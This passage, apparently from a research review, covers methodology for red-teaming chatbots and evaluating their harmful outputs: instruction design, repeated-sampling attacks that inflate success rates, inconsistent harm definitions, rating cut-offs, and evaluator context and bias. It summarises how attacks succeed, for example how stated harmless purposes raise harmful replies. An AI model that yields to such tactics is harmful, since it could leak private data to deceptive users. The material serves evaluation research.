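Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a formal definition may make a refusal more likely. But they did not assign examples and definitions at random. Only the Anthropic and UK sets contained examples, and only the Meta and UK sets contained definitions. The UK set was also more than twice as long as any other. Its length, or anything else unusual about these few sets, could have caused the differences in the table.

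In a replication, a stronger model wrote the instructions and the attacks, and the differences pointed the same way. However, on the paper's main test, neither examples nor definitions had a significant effect when the statistical model included a term for each original set of instructions. The researchers then removed that term because it overlapped with examples and definitions, and both effects became highly significant. But the thousands of attacks provide evidence about only the five sets of instructions they were based on. Leaving out the term for each set makes chance differences between sets look real, just as leaving out the terms for individual evaluators does for differences between evaluators.

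The level of detail is a better test because the researchers varied it deliberately within every set, but adding detail also changed the subject. The detailed instructions for autonomy asked for a long passage from a copyrighted novel, and those for psychological harm concerned self-harm. More detail lowered the success rate for autonomy and physical harm, but for psychological harm the most detailed instructions had the highest rate, at 22.7 per cent. Against GLM-5.2, one of the better-defended chatbots, 13.9 per cent of attacks based on the broad instructions about physical harm succeeded, but only about 5 per cent did once the instructions mentioned loss of life. An organiser who named only the gravest danger might therefore overestimate this chatbot's safety.

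The researchers also estimated how much the success rate typically varied between chatbots, kinds of harm and sets of instructions. They measured this in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A difference of one standard deviation between chatbots multiplied the odds by 1.31. The figure was 1.24 for the kind of harm and 1.16 for the original set of instructions, after allowing for length, examples and definitions. From a starting rate of 17 per cent, these shifts would raise success to about 21, 20 and 19 per cent.

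Feffer and colleagues conclude that instructions affect the result nearly as much as the choice of chatbot does, which is true of the five chatbots in their main experiment, all about equally easy to attack. When they added a much better-defended commercial model, the typical difference in odds between chatbots rose to a factor of about 5.7, while the effects of the instructions stayed similar. Better instructions are an easy way to find more harm, but they would not make a poorly defended chatbot look well defended.

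It is also unclear whether people would respond as the agents did. Feffer and colleagues found that examples in instructions for people often contrast valid findings with invalid ones, while examples for agents usually show an attack to imitate. A person who reads an example might copy it, or might assume that someone else has covered it and try something new. A higher success rate would not show which response is better, because an organiser may learn less from 50 variations on one example than from five different failures. The researchers say their simulations cannot replace studies of people, and they call for such studies.

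A red-teaming exercise cannot rule out harms that nobody looked for, so organisers need to decide deliberately which harms to cover. Weidinger and colleagues did this with software that spread the attacks evenly across rules and target groups. They could add more requirements to each attack, but only as many as a red-teamer could keep in mind.

### When two success rates are comparable

Instructions also determine how many attempts a red-teamer gets. If a chatbot reveals an address in 5 per cent of attempts, a red-teamer who asks once has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding. One who can ask 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. Either figure could be reported as the attack success rate.

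Chouldechova and colleagues found such a comparison in published research on automated attacks. One method had a reported success rate of 89 per cent and a rival had 31 per cent, but the first method collected 392 replies to each request and selected the most harmful, while the rival collected one. A request that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. The researchers also ran their own test, sending an older Meta model a set of plain requests 50 times each, with the model set to vary its replies a lot. At least one attempt succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests. The best of 17 specialised methods had a reported rate of 88 per cent, though with a different judge.

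They compare this to a medical trial that measures survival after two years for one treatment and three years for another. Adding patients would not fix such a trial, because it compares different quantities. They argue that two success rates are comparable only if the underlying quantities are worth comparing and each rate measures its quantity accurately. Organisers therefore need to specify what counts as success, the population of requests of interest and the conditions of the attack.

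Harmless requests, such as the question about dating apps, can undermine a comparison even if everyone has the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also examined ten requests about political activities that an earlier study had treated as violations of AI companies' policies. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the requests, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80 per cent for this category.

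These conditions matter when an organisation uses a rate to claim that one chatbot is safer than another, or safer than it was last year. An exercise doesn't need to meet them to show that a failure is possible. For example, a single transcript in which a chatbot reveals a real address is enough to show that it can leak one, whatever the instructions were.

### What counts as harmful

Many researchers don't decide for themselves what evaluators should count as harmful. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm, 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the AI model that did the judging, and only five developed their own. Some papers combined approaches.

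The eight automated evaluators that Wan and colleagues compared show how much this matters. Half of the 1,040 replies came from each of two older Meta chatbots. Success rates ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent for a single chatbot, and from about 3.2 to 6.5 per cent for both together. Four of the evaluators show why:

| Evaluator | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Missed, of 48 human-labelled successes | Other replies flagged |
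|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | | |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o with written criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

Llama 2 was easier to attack than Llama 3 according to the HarmBench classifier, but harder according to OpenAI Moderation. The human labels showed little difference. Only the OpenAI Moderation result remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running several tests, and it came mostly from mistakes. Of the 34 Llama 3 replies that OpenAI Moderation flagged and the human did not, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

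The overall rate can look plausible despite errors like these. OpenAI Moderation flagged 58 replies and the human counted 48 as successes, but only 13 replies were in both groups.

Other disagreements came from different ideas of what counts as a success. When asked for fake news, a chatbot wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. An evaluator who asks whether the chatbot obeyed the request could call this a success, but one who asks whether the story could do harm probably would not. In another case, a chatbot agreed to explain how to make a bomb but then gave a recipe for a sauce. The human annotator recorded a failure because the reply did not fulfil the request, even though the chatbot had not refused.

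The human column reflects one researcher's rule, which required a plausible harmful effect for fake news but not for hacking, so it is not a neutral standard for these cases. Of the 16 Llama 3 successes that the HarmBench classifier missed, 14 were replies to requests for misinformation. A human with a stricter rule for misinformation might have agreed with the classifier on some of them.

Rules for human evaluators differ in similar ways. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), annotators judged whether a reply would materially help someone do harm, regardless of how polished it was. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), two annotators treated discussion of a risk as safe unless the reply recommended or normalised the dangerous action. They reached a kappa of 0.66 on the 45 replies both labelled. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) counted a reply as unsafe if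 it had at least one listed unsafe feature and no exemption applied.

These rules could lead to different verdicts on the home address. A search for refusal phrases would mark the reply as safe if its privacy warning included "I'm sorry", even though the reply then gave the address. A rule about material help would count a real address as harmful but probably not an invented one. A list of unsafe features might count both as harmful, unless it exempted invented addresses.

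### How much guidance people need

A short definition may do little to make people apply the same standard. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), three groups of 20 annotators labelled the same 200 Twitter posts for hate speech. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.20 in the group that gave their own opinions and 0.15 in the group that was given a short definition and asked "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" It was 0.78 in the group that was asked the same question but given detailed guidelines.

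The detailed guidelines evidently helped because they settled cases that a short definition or a general policy like Google's leaves open. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, three experts had training and a detailed description of each type of harm, and all three gave the same label to 97.9 per cent of replies before discussing any disagreements.

Detailed guidelines are useful when an organisation has decided what to prohibit, but they are a poor way to find out what the public considers harmful, because they replace the annotators' opinions with the organisation's.

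### Cut-offs on rating scales

When evaluators score harm on a scale, the measured success rate depends on which scores count as a successful attack. One of the AI judges that Wan and colleagues tested rated harm from 1 to 5. From the same ratings, the success rate was 4.6 per cent if scores of 3 or more counted and 1.3 per cent if only the maximum score did, as in some published studies.

A different judge scored outputs from 0 to 10, and changing its cut-off moved the rate only between 5.6 and 6.2 per cent, because most of its scores were near 0 or 10. The choice of cut-off matters most when many scores fall close to it. Human ratings of borderline outputs are likely to fall there, so the choice could have a large effect in an exercise that concentrates on difficult cases.

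A cut-off can even reverse a comparison. In this invented example, evaluators rate 100 replies from each of two chatbots on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Chatbot | Replies rated 3 | Replies rated 4 | Success rate, counting 3 and 4 | Success rate, counting only 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2 | 14% | 2% |
| B | 4 | 6 | 10% | 6% |

If chatbot A produces more harmful replies but chatbot B produces more of the worst ones, the cut-off for counting a reply as harmful determines which appears safer. Neither a low nor a high cut-off is wrong, but an organiser who chooses between them after seeing the scores can decide the result. Fixing the cut-off beforehand prevents this. Publishing how many replies received each score also lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on the cut-off.

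### Asking about facts or about rules

Evaluators can also give different verdicts depending on whether they are asked what an output contains or whether it breaks a rule. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this with paid online workers, using four simple invented rules about office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features.

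For school meals, one group looked at photographs and said whether each of three features, such as high sugar content, was present. This group did not see the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if a person said any of the features was present. Another group read the rule, said whether the meal broke it, and then selected the features that justified their answer. Each setting had 2,000 items, and 20 people in each group judged each item.

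People found more violations when they answered the factual questions. The share who found a violation differed between the groups by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and dogs. The two methods should have given the same result, because the rules depended entirely on the features.

Part of the gap could come from combining three answers, because a single mistaken yes is enough to record a violation. But the people who judged whether the rule was broken were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features, which combining answers can't explain. They might have avoided selecting a feature that contradicted the verdict they had just given. To check this, the researchers asked about the features first on part of the material, and the verdicts did not change significantly.

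The study also tested two other explanations for the gap. Telling the factual group about the setting, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove it. Asking about complying with the rule rather than breaking it made no significant difference either.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt before accusing them of breaking a rule, because a wrong accusation could hurt someone. In signal detection terms, people would then have a higher threshold for reporting a violation than for reporting that a feature is present. The experiment did not test this directly. If the explanation is right, the effect might be weaker for AI outputs, because evaluators may worry less about wrongly accusing a chatbot.

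The evidence of a difference between the groups was weakest for written comments, the material closest to a chatbot's replies. The groups differed significantly on only 3.5 per cent of the comments, compared with 37.8 per cent of the meals. Up to 5 per cent of items could show a significant difference by chance, so chance alone could explain the differences on individual comments. However, the average difference across all the comments was significant.

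Red-teaming exercises use both kinds of question. Weidinger and colleagues asked annotators whether a chatbot had broken a rule. Aroyo and colleagues combined each rater's answers to 16 questions, much as Balagopalan and colleagues combined the factual group's answers. If the same effect occurs with chatbots, raters' combined answers would indicate more harm than asking about the rule directly, even for identical conversations. The effect could also carry over to automated evaluators that learn from human labels. When Balagopalan and colleagues trained software on the factual answers, it flagged more rule violations than people did when they judged the rule directly.

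### The same questions on different screens

The layout of a labeling task can change the labels even when the definitions are identical. For *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues recruited 917 people in the United States to label tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone read the same tutorial, with definitions and examples. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts and collected three labels per tweet under each layout, for 3,000 tweets.

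| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 31.8% | 59.0% |

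The single screen produced the lowest rates for both labels. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common layout, because it needs the fewest clicks. Research on surveys has found that people often settle for the first answer that seems good enough, so someone who has ticked "offensive" may move on without considering whether the tweet is also hate speech. Putting each question on a separate screen makes them answer both.

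The larger differences are probably real, but the smaller ones may be due to chance. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets, so a few strict people could raise the rate for a whole layout. If strictness accounted for a fifth of the variation in labels, chance would typically produce a difference of about two percentage points between layouts. The gap between the lowest and highest rates of hate speech is 6.7 points, well above that. The gap between the two orders on separate screens is smaller than that, at 1.4 points, though the paper reports it as significant.

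An earlier experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues found a larger effect of question order. People labelled 46.6 per cent of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3 per cent when it came second. Question order can affect labels, but an organiser could not use either experiment to correct the results of another exercise.

Kern and colleagues also compared the majority label for each tweet under different layouts. Agreement was only moderate, with an alpha between 0.48 and 0.60 for hate speech. The different layouts may explain part of the disagreement, but two groups using the same layout would also have disagreed, especially since each majority label was based on only three labels. Assigning two groups to each layout would have shown how much disagreement occurs even when the layout is the same.

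Nobody knows which layout gave the most accurate labels, because the researchers had no independent answers to check them against. It is therefore safest to use the same layout whenever results have to be compared.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can't allow for any of these effects unless they know what instructions the red-teamers and evaluators read. Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020) complained in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?* that researchers who asked people to evaluate computer-written text often didn't report the wording of their questions. They proposed that every study include a statement on how it conducted its human evaluation. Balagopalan and colleagues want studies to report whether people judged facts or rule violations, and Kern and colleagues want them to report the task's design.

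A useful report on the home-address exercise would include the red-teamers' instructions, with any examples, and give the time and number of attempts they were allowed. It would state whether an invented address counted as harmful and whether a privacy warning made a reply acceptable. It would also show the evaluators' questions in their original order and layout, along with the scale, the cut-off and the number of replies at each score.

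When software does any of the judging, Wan and colleagues recommend reporting its exact prompt and version and checking its judgements against a small set of human labels. They also suggest using more than one evaluator for comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that organisers report the software's error rates separately for each chatbot, because an overall accuracy figure can hide a bias against one of them.

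Evaluators could also record which part of the guidelines led to each label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that most projects lose this information. With it, an organiser could tell whether two people disagreed about the privacy rule or applied different rules, and could relabel only the affected replies if a rule changed. However, people may choose a label first and then look for a guideline to justify it.

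Organisations can't always publish their full instructions, because detailed instructions for attacking a chatbot could help people misuse it. Feffer and colleagues suggest that organisations that can't do so at least describe their instructions in each of the thirteen respects. Labelling guidelines can be confidential too. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) reports that its annotators used internal guidelines with more instructions and examples than Microsoft's public definitions of harmful content, and that compliance requirements prevent the guidelines' release. Given how differently people labelled hate speech with a short definition and with full guidelines, the public definitions may reveal little about how the annotators decided difficult cases. An organisation that cannot publish its guidelines could still let an outside auditor read them in confidence and relabel a sample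 of the replies.

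## What evaluators are told about the user and the situation

Two evaluators can follow the same guidelines exactly and still disagree about an answer if they know different things about who asked for it and why. In privacy research, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity deals with this dependence on context. It holds that sharing personal information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting. A patient's diagnosis can go to a specialist, for example, but not to the patient's employer. The theory describes each flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared, such as confidentiality.

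### The same request in two contexts

In *CASE-Bench*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) applied this theory to requests that look harmful. They gave each of 450 requests from an existing safety test two contexts, one meant to make the request safe to answer and one meant to make it unsafe. Each context followed the theory's categories, specifying details such as who was sending the information, who would receive it and for what purpose. About 21 crowdworkers labelled each of the 900 combinations safe or unsafe. The researchers chose the number of crowdworkers with a power analysis, which estimates how many people a study needs to detect a difference between conditions.

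The context had a large and statistically significant effect on people's labels (p < 0.0001). The p-value is weak evidence of the effect's size, because the study was so big. If the researchers compared about 9,450 judgements in each kind of context and treated them as independent, a gap of three percentage points would have been enough to produce that p-value. The contexts were also written to push labels in opposite directions, so the ordinary details that evaluators usually have, such as a user's job, probably have a smaller effect.

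The benchmark gives each combination the label that most of its annotators chose, which can exaggerate or hide the effect of context. If people are evenly divided about a request in both contexts, the two majorities will differ half the time by chance. But if the share who choose "safe" falls from 90 to 55 per cent, the majority label stays the same even though a third of people would have changed their minds. The researchers also recorded the share who chose "safe" for each combination, which is a better measure.

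According to the *CASE-Bench* data notes, requests about child-related crimes count as unsafe whatever the context. The researchers carried this rule over from the earlier safety test, so these labels are not evidence of how annotators would have judged the requests.

### Which changes are justified

A request for some classic jokes shows when context should change an evaluator's verdict. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the request two possible motives. Suppose the chatbot replies with ten old jokes about chickens crossing roads. An evaluator who knows nothing about the user would pass the reply, and should still pass it after learning that the user is a humorist compiling a coffee-table book.

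In the third condition, the user wants jokes that could be used to offend particular groups. Some evaluators might mistakenly fail the reply even if all the jokes are about chickens, which wouldn't help the user offend anyone. Disapproving of the user is not a reason to call the output harmful. If one of the jokes mocks a nationality, the user's motive makes it more likely that someone will be hurt, so a harsher verdict is reasonable. Motive matters much more when the output is a home address, because a stalker could use it as easily as a court officer could.

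It also matters whether the chatbot was given the context. If only the evaluator has been told that the user is a stalker, the address is still dangerous, but the chatbot had no way to detect this particular danger. Evaluators should use everything they know when judging how much harm the output could do, but only the information available to the chatbot when judging whether it behaved acceptably.

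Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked 480 people to play a user with either a benign or a malicious motive, and found that the motive had almost no effect on how they judged AI replies. Each person rated eight replies, ranging from flat refusals to full answers, for qualities such as helpfulness and ethical appropriateness. People preferred full answers whatever their assigned motive, and their ratings depended mainly on whether the reply matched their expectations.

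This does not necessarily contradict Sun and colleagues' results. Many of the requests were as mild as the one for jokes, so a bad motive may have added little danger. If people's expectations also depended on their motive, some of the motive's effect would show up as an effect of expectations. Playing the user probably also made a difference, since someone who has just asked for something wants to get it. Red-teamers who judge their own attacks are in a similar position.

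Instructions often don't make clear whose safety an evaluator should consider, so an evaluator asked only whether an output is safe has to guess. *Just a strange pic* (2025) found that annotators rating AI-generated images gave different scores for harm to themselves and harm to others. Among women annotators, the gap between the two scores was the same whether or not the image showed women. The study could not determine which "others" the annotators had in mind.

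### Advice that is safe for one user and dangerous for another

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get in shape for a big event, and it suggests regular exercise and a moderate cut in calories, to no fewer than 1,200 a day. This advice is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

*Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues) reports a study of health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, covering facts such as income, health and social support. The chatbots received only a plain question. A judge then scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe),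 either for a generic user or for the person in a particular profile.

No people rated the answers. The judge was another AI model, OpenAI's o3. These are its average scores across the three chatbots:

| What the judge knew about the user | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Low vulnerability | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| High vulnerability | 2.9 | 3.0 |

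When the judge had no profile of the user, it rated the advice about as safe as it did for people with few problems. It rated the same advice about two points lower for highly vulnerable users.

The direction of this result is believable, but its size is uncertain. The researchers asked for high-vulnerability profiles that combined several risks, and the professionals first described how unsafe advice could hurt each client, so the design made lower scores almost certain. Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's scores against those of human experts. They suggest that the similar pattern across all three chatbots and both subjects is preliminary evidence that o3 was a reliable judge. But o3 scored everything, so any bias it had would also have appeared across all the chatbots and subjects.

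A real user might mention some of these facts, and the chatbot could then adapt. Kempermann and colleagues therefore added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. They chose the facts using either professionals' rankings of what mattered most for safe advice or ordinary users' rankings of what they would be most likely to mention. The two groups largely agreed. For health questions, their top five had an average of 4.5 facts in common.

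The added facts raised the scores for highly vulnerable users from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the scores the judge gave without a profile. The effect could be smaller in practice, because people may not disclose as much as they say they would. An organiser who tests only plain questions will miss these risks, and adding a few personal details to the questions isn't enough unless evaluators also see the full profile.

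### Whether AI judges respond to context as people do

AI judges sometimes label an answer unsafe even when the context makes it safe. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* compares the labels of seven older models with those of the human majority. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the majority 89 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 78 per cent. Sun and colleagues found notable mismatches in safe contexts, particularly for commercial models.

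More recent models have a similar problem. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. On 194 English requests that were hard to judge without knowing unfamiliar slang or recent events, explaining these raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10 per cent. The F1 score combines how many unsafe requests a judge catches with how many of its flags are correct. Irrelevant explanations did little harm. But when the researchers changed the definition of "unsafe", the judges mostly kept to the standard they had learned in training.

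These judges could therefore apply a new definition of a word, but they tended not to change their verdict when told that something they rated unsafe was allowed. That may be why o3 responded so strongly to the profiles of vulnerable users, which gave it new facts without requiring it to change its standard. Even if an AI judge agrees with people when there is no context, it may not respond to a new context as they would, so organisers need to compare AI and human judgements in each context the exercise covers.

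### Judging a reply without the conversation

The context given to evaluators can also include earlier messages in the conversation. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) asked crowdworkers to judge whether replies from 40 conversations about films were relevant to the user's request, and how useful they were. The workers saw none, some or all of the preceding dialogue. People wrote the replies, and none were dangerous, so the study is only indirect evidence about red-teaming.

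Workers who saw less of the conversation gave more favourable ratings. Siro and colleagues suggest that they had no evidence against the reply and gave it the benefit of the doubt. Agreement, measured by kappa, also changed:

| Earlier dialogue shown | Agreement on relevance | Agreement on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Some | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.56 |

More context helped workers agree about relevance, but seeing the full conversation slightly lowered their agreement about usefulness. When judging usefulness, they also saw the user's next message, which often showed whether the reply had helped. The full conversation seems to have made this harder to tell. With only 40 replies, some of these differences could be due to chance.

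Showing workers only the user's first request produced ratings about as consistent as showing them everything, and took much less effort. This worked because people looking for a film usually say what they want at the start. It would be risky in red-teaming, where an attacker may begin with innocent questions and reveal the real aim later.

Harm can also build up over several replies. A chatbot might give the town where someone lives in one reply, the street in another and the house number in a third. An evaluator who reads each reply separately might pass all three, although together they reveal the address. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026), which tested how chatbots respond when users explain themselves, gave each conversation the score of its worst reply. This method would not catch the revealed address. It also makes long conversations look worse, because they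 contain more replies that an evaluator could flag by mistake.

Many red-teaming datasets contain no conversations longer than one request and reply. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, 19 of whom worked only with these single exchanges. The practitioners often chose data because it was large, available or accepted among researchers, and they mostly considered risks to people in general rather than to groups such as children or older adults. Few began by asking what the system was for. One who did asked whether it was for an insurance company or some other business, then chose what to test.

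Some of them knew that this made judging harder. One was unsure whether requests about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the country where he did his research. Yet none of the 22 had worked on red-teaming with anyone outside computer science.

The interviews do not show how common these omissions are in companies. Fifteen of the practitioners were PhD students, and only three of the 16 people the researchers invited from industry took part. A company that tests its own product knows where it will use the system and may have records of real conversations. But if companies reuse public datasets, their evaluators will also have no user, service or earlier conversation to consider.

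### When the user is lying

The main objection to using context is that anyone can invent it. If an evaluator excuses a leaked address because the user claimed to be a court officer, a stalker can get the same address by making the same claim. The annotators for Sun and colleagues could assume each context was true, but a chatbot usually has no evidence beyond what the user says.

A good explanation can even be a warning sign. This happens whenever people who mean harm are more likely than honest people to explain themselves. Honest people may not think to give a reason, while those who mean harm have more need of an excuse. To take invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people ask for a private address and 50 of them mean harm. If 285 of the 950 honest users and 30 of the 50 who mean harm give a reason, then 9.5 per cent of the 315 people who give a reason mean harm, compared with 5 per cent of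 everyone who asked.

Chatbots do become less cautious when users explain themselves. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues simulated 5,970 conversations in which a user with a harmless aim began with a request that looked harmful. Software wrote the user's messages and GPT-5.2 scored the replies, counting 4 or 5 out of 5 as harmful. In conversations where the user explained the harmless aim, the share with at least one harmful reply was well above the share of first replies that were harmful:

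| Chatbot | First reply harmful | Any reply harmful, after explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.3% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 9.4% | 65.0% |

Part of the increase comes from counting several replies instead of one. But the researchers also ran conversations of the same lengths in which the user only complained, rephrased the request or made small talk. Harm scores rose less in those conversations for all 14 chatbots, so the explanations also had an effect. Repeating the request with a harmless purpose attached raised harm scores more than twice as much as stating the purpose alone.

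The researchers addressed the risk of deception by using harmless aims that people had already checked. This ensured that the simulated users were honest, but a dishonest user could send the same messages and get the same replies. Evaluators who judged those replies only by the stated aim would miss that danger.

Ignoring everything users say about themselves would also be a mistake. In their first reply, the same chatbots gave 10.5 to 37.6 per cent of the harmless information the user needed, but 25 to 72 per cent when the request stated its purpose. If evaluators treat every explanation as a lie, they will mark many of these useful answers as failures and encourage developers to build chatbots that refuse too much.

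Evaluators can avoid both mistakes by judging an answer twice, once as if the stated context were true and once as if it were false. The chicken jokes are harmless either way. Giving out an address is acceptable only if the user's claim is true, so the verdict should depend on how likely that is and how much damage a liar could do. In the example above, there are about 9.5 honest users for every liar among those who give a reason, so giving out the address would do more good than harm only if the harm from one liar were less than about 9.5 times the benefit to one honest user. That is unlikely if the liar is a stalker.

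Independent checks can make a user's claims about themselves more credible. If a hospital lets only registered dietitians log in to its chatbot, for example, a claim to be a dietitian is much more credible there than on a public website. Evaluators should know whether such a check exists, but they shouldn't assume it works if the exercise is also meant to test it.

### What an audit record should state

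*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for reporting how an evaluation was done. It covers who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. Auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They should include the system's intended use in the description of what they evaluated, and the kinds of attacker or misuse they considered in their assumptions.

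The researchers scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (reported in full). All 20 said something about what they had evaluated, and the average score for this was 1.25. That score also covers things like the type of test, so it doesn't show how many reports described the intended use. Only 12 reports stated any assumptions, and none did so in full. The scores measure how much the reports disclosed, so a badly run evaluation could still score well.

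For a red-team exercise, the record needs more detail about what the evaluators knew. The entries for the leaked home address might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Service and users | Public chatbot, open to adults in the UK |
| What the evaluator saw | The whole conversation, but no user profile |
| What the chatbot saw | The same conversation |
| User's stated purpose | Delivering court papers |
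| Evidence for that purpose | None |
| People who could be harmed | The person at the address |
| Verdict if the purpose is true | Acceptable |
| Verdict if the purpose is false | Harmful |

The record should also state whether a real user supplied the context or the organisers invented it, and what evaluators were told to assume when information was missing. Without that instruction, one evaluator may imagine the user is a court officer and another may imagine a stalker, and their disagreement will look like a difference in strictness.

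Staufer and colleagues also want auditors to state when their findings will expire, for example if developers retrain the model or deploy it somewhere new. A company that moves its chatbot from a public website to a service for teenagers could then see which verdicts depended on the users being adults and have evaluators judge those answers again.

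## What evaluators expect of the system, and the influence of AI verdicts

Evaluators usually have some idea of what a system is like before they read any of its output. They may have been told in a briefing that it is safe, or heard that a colleague found a leak in it last week. Such a belief can change a verdict in three ways. First, it can affect how thoroughly they search. A reviewer who suspects that a chatbot gives out private data will read a long reply to the end in case it contains a house number, while one who trusts the chatbot may stop at the privacy warning. Second, it can raise or lower their threshold for calling something harmful. Third, it can affect how they interpret ambiguous evidence. If a reply mentions "14 Mill Lane" without naming a town, a suspicious reviewer may take it for someone's real address and a trusting one for a made-up example.

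A closer search can make a reviewer more accurate, because it turns up evidence that others miss. The other two effects mostly change how many outputs the reviewer flags. Hardly anyone has tested these effects on red-teamers, so the best evidence comes from professions where researchers could show experts the same case with different background information.

### Fingerprint examiners and the case story

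Researchers can test fingerprint examiners by slipping their own old cases back into their work. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, did this with five experts. Each received a pair of prints that they had earlier declared a match, but was falsely told that it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. As The Psychologist reported, only one expert still called the prints a match, three said they did not match, and one could not decide.

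*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* shows that examiners also change their minds when nobody has told them a story. But even if they normally reversed one match in ten, at least four out of five would do so only about once in 2,000 tries, so the story clearly had an effect. It also nearly gave away the answer, so the result is weak evidence about milder hints.

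In *Why Experts Make Errors*, Dror and Charlton (2006) had six fingerprint experts re-judge prints they had judged before, in 48 trials. The experts changed six of their earlier decisions, and only two experts were consistent throughout. Changes were most common when the prints were difficult and when the expert had extra information about the case, such as a confession.

This experiment is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that examiners changed 17 per cent of their judgements after hearing of a confession or an alibi, but the experiment found six changes in 48 trials, which is 12.5 per cent. Both figures would be correct if examiners heard such information in half the trials, and changed four judgements in those 24 trials and two in the other 24. Chance alone would split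 six changes at least that unevenly two times in three.

Later work supports the general finding, but the effect does not always run in the same direction. DNA analysts formed different opinions of the same sample when they knew that a suspect had accepted a plea bargain, and researchers have found similar effects in toxicology, bloodstain analysis and digital forensics. However, in a 2009 fingerprint experiment by another team, biasing information made experts more cautious. They reached fewer definite conclusions than the control group and made fewer errors.

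Context affects judgements most when the evidence is unclear. The National Institute of Justice's *Does Contextual Information Affect Expert Opinions* (2006) describes work by Dror in which an emotional story made people more likely to see a match between fingerprints when the prints were ambiguous, but not when they clearly differed. If the same is true of AI outputs, briefings will most affect judgements of the borderline replies that determine many attack success rates.

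Some crime laboratories now withhold information that an examiner does not need for the comparison. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* reports a persistent objection that context makes decisions more accurate, since a suspect who has confessed is more likely to have left the print. Bill Thompson answered this objection in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, using a signal detection model fitted to data on real examiners' accuracy. He showed that when irrelevant information lowers an examiner's decision threshold, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly.

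The invented briefings used earlier to explain thresholds show how this could happen in a safety audit. After the neutral briefing, evaluators were four times as likely to flag a harmful output as a harmless one, but only 2.6 times as likely after the suspicious briefing. If the chatbot's record suggests that one output in ten is harmful, a flag raises the probability of harm to 31 per cent after the neutral briefing, but only to 23 per cent after the suspicious one. A manager who knows about the bad record and treats the flag as independent evidence will count the record twice.

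The comparison with fingerprints has limits. Two prints either came from the same finger or did not, but evaluators of AI outputs often have no such fact to find, so expectations can probably influence their judgements more. A confession is also irrelevant to whether two prints match, whereas some background is relevant to whether an output is harmful, so an organiser cannot simply withhold all background from evaluators.

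### Pressure in financial audits

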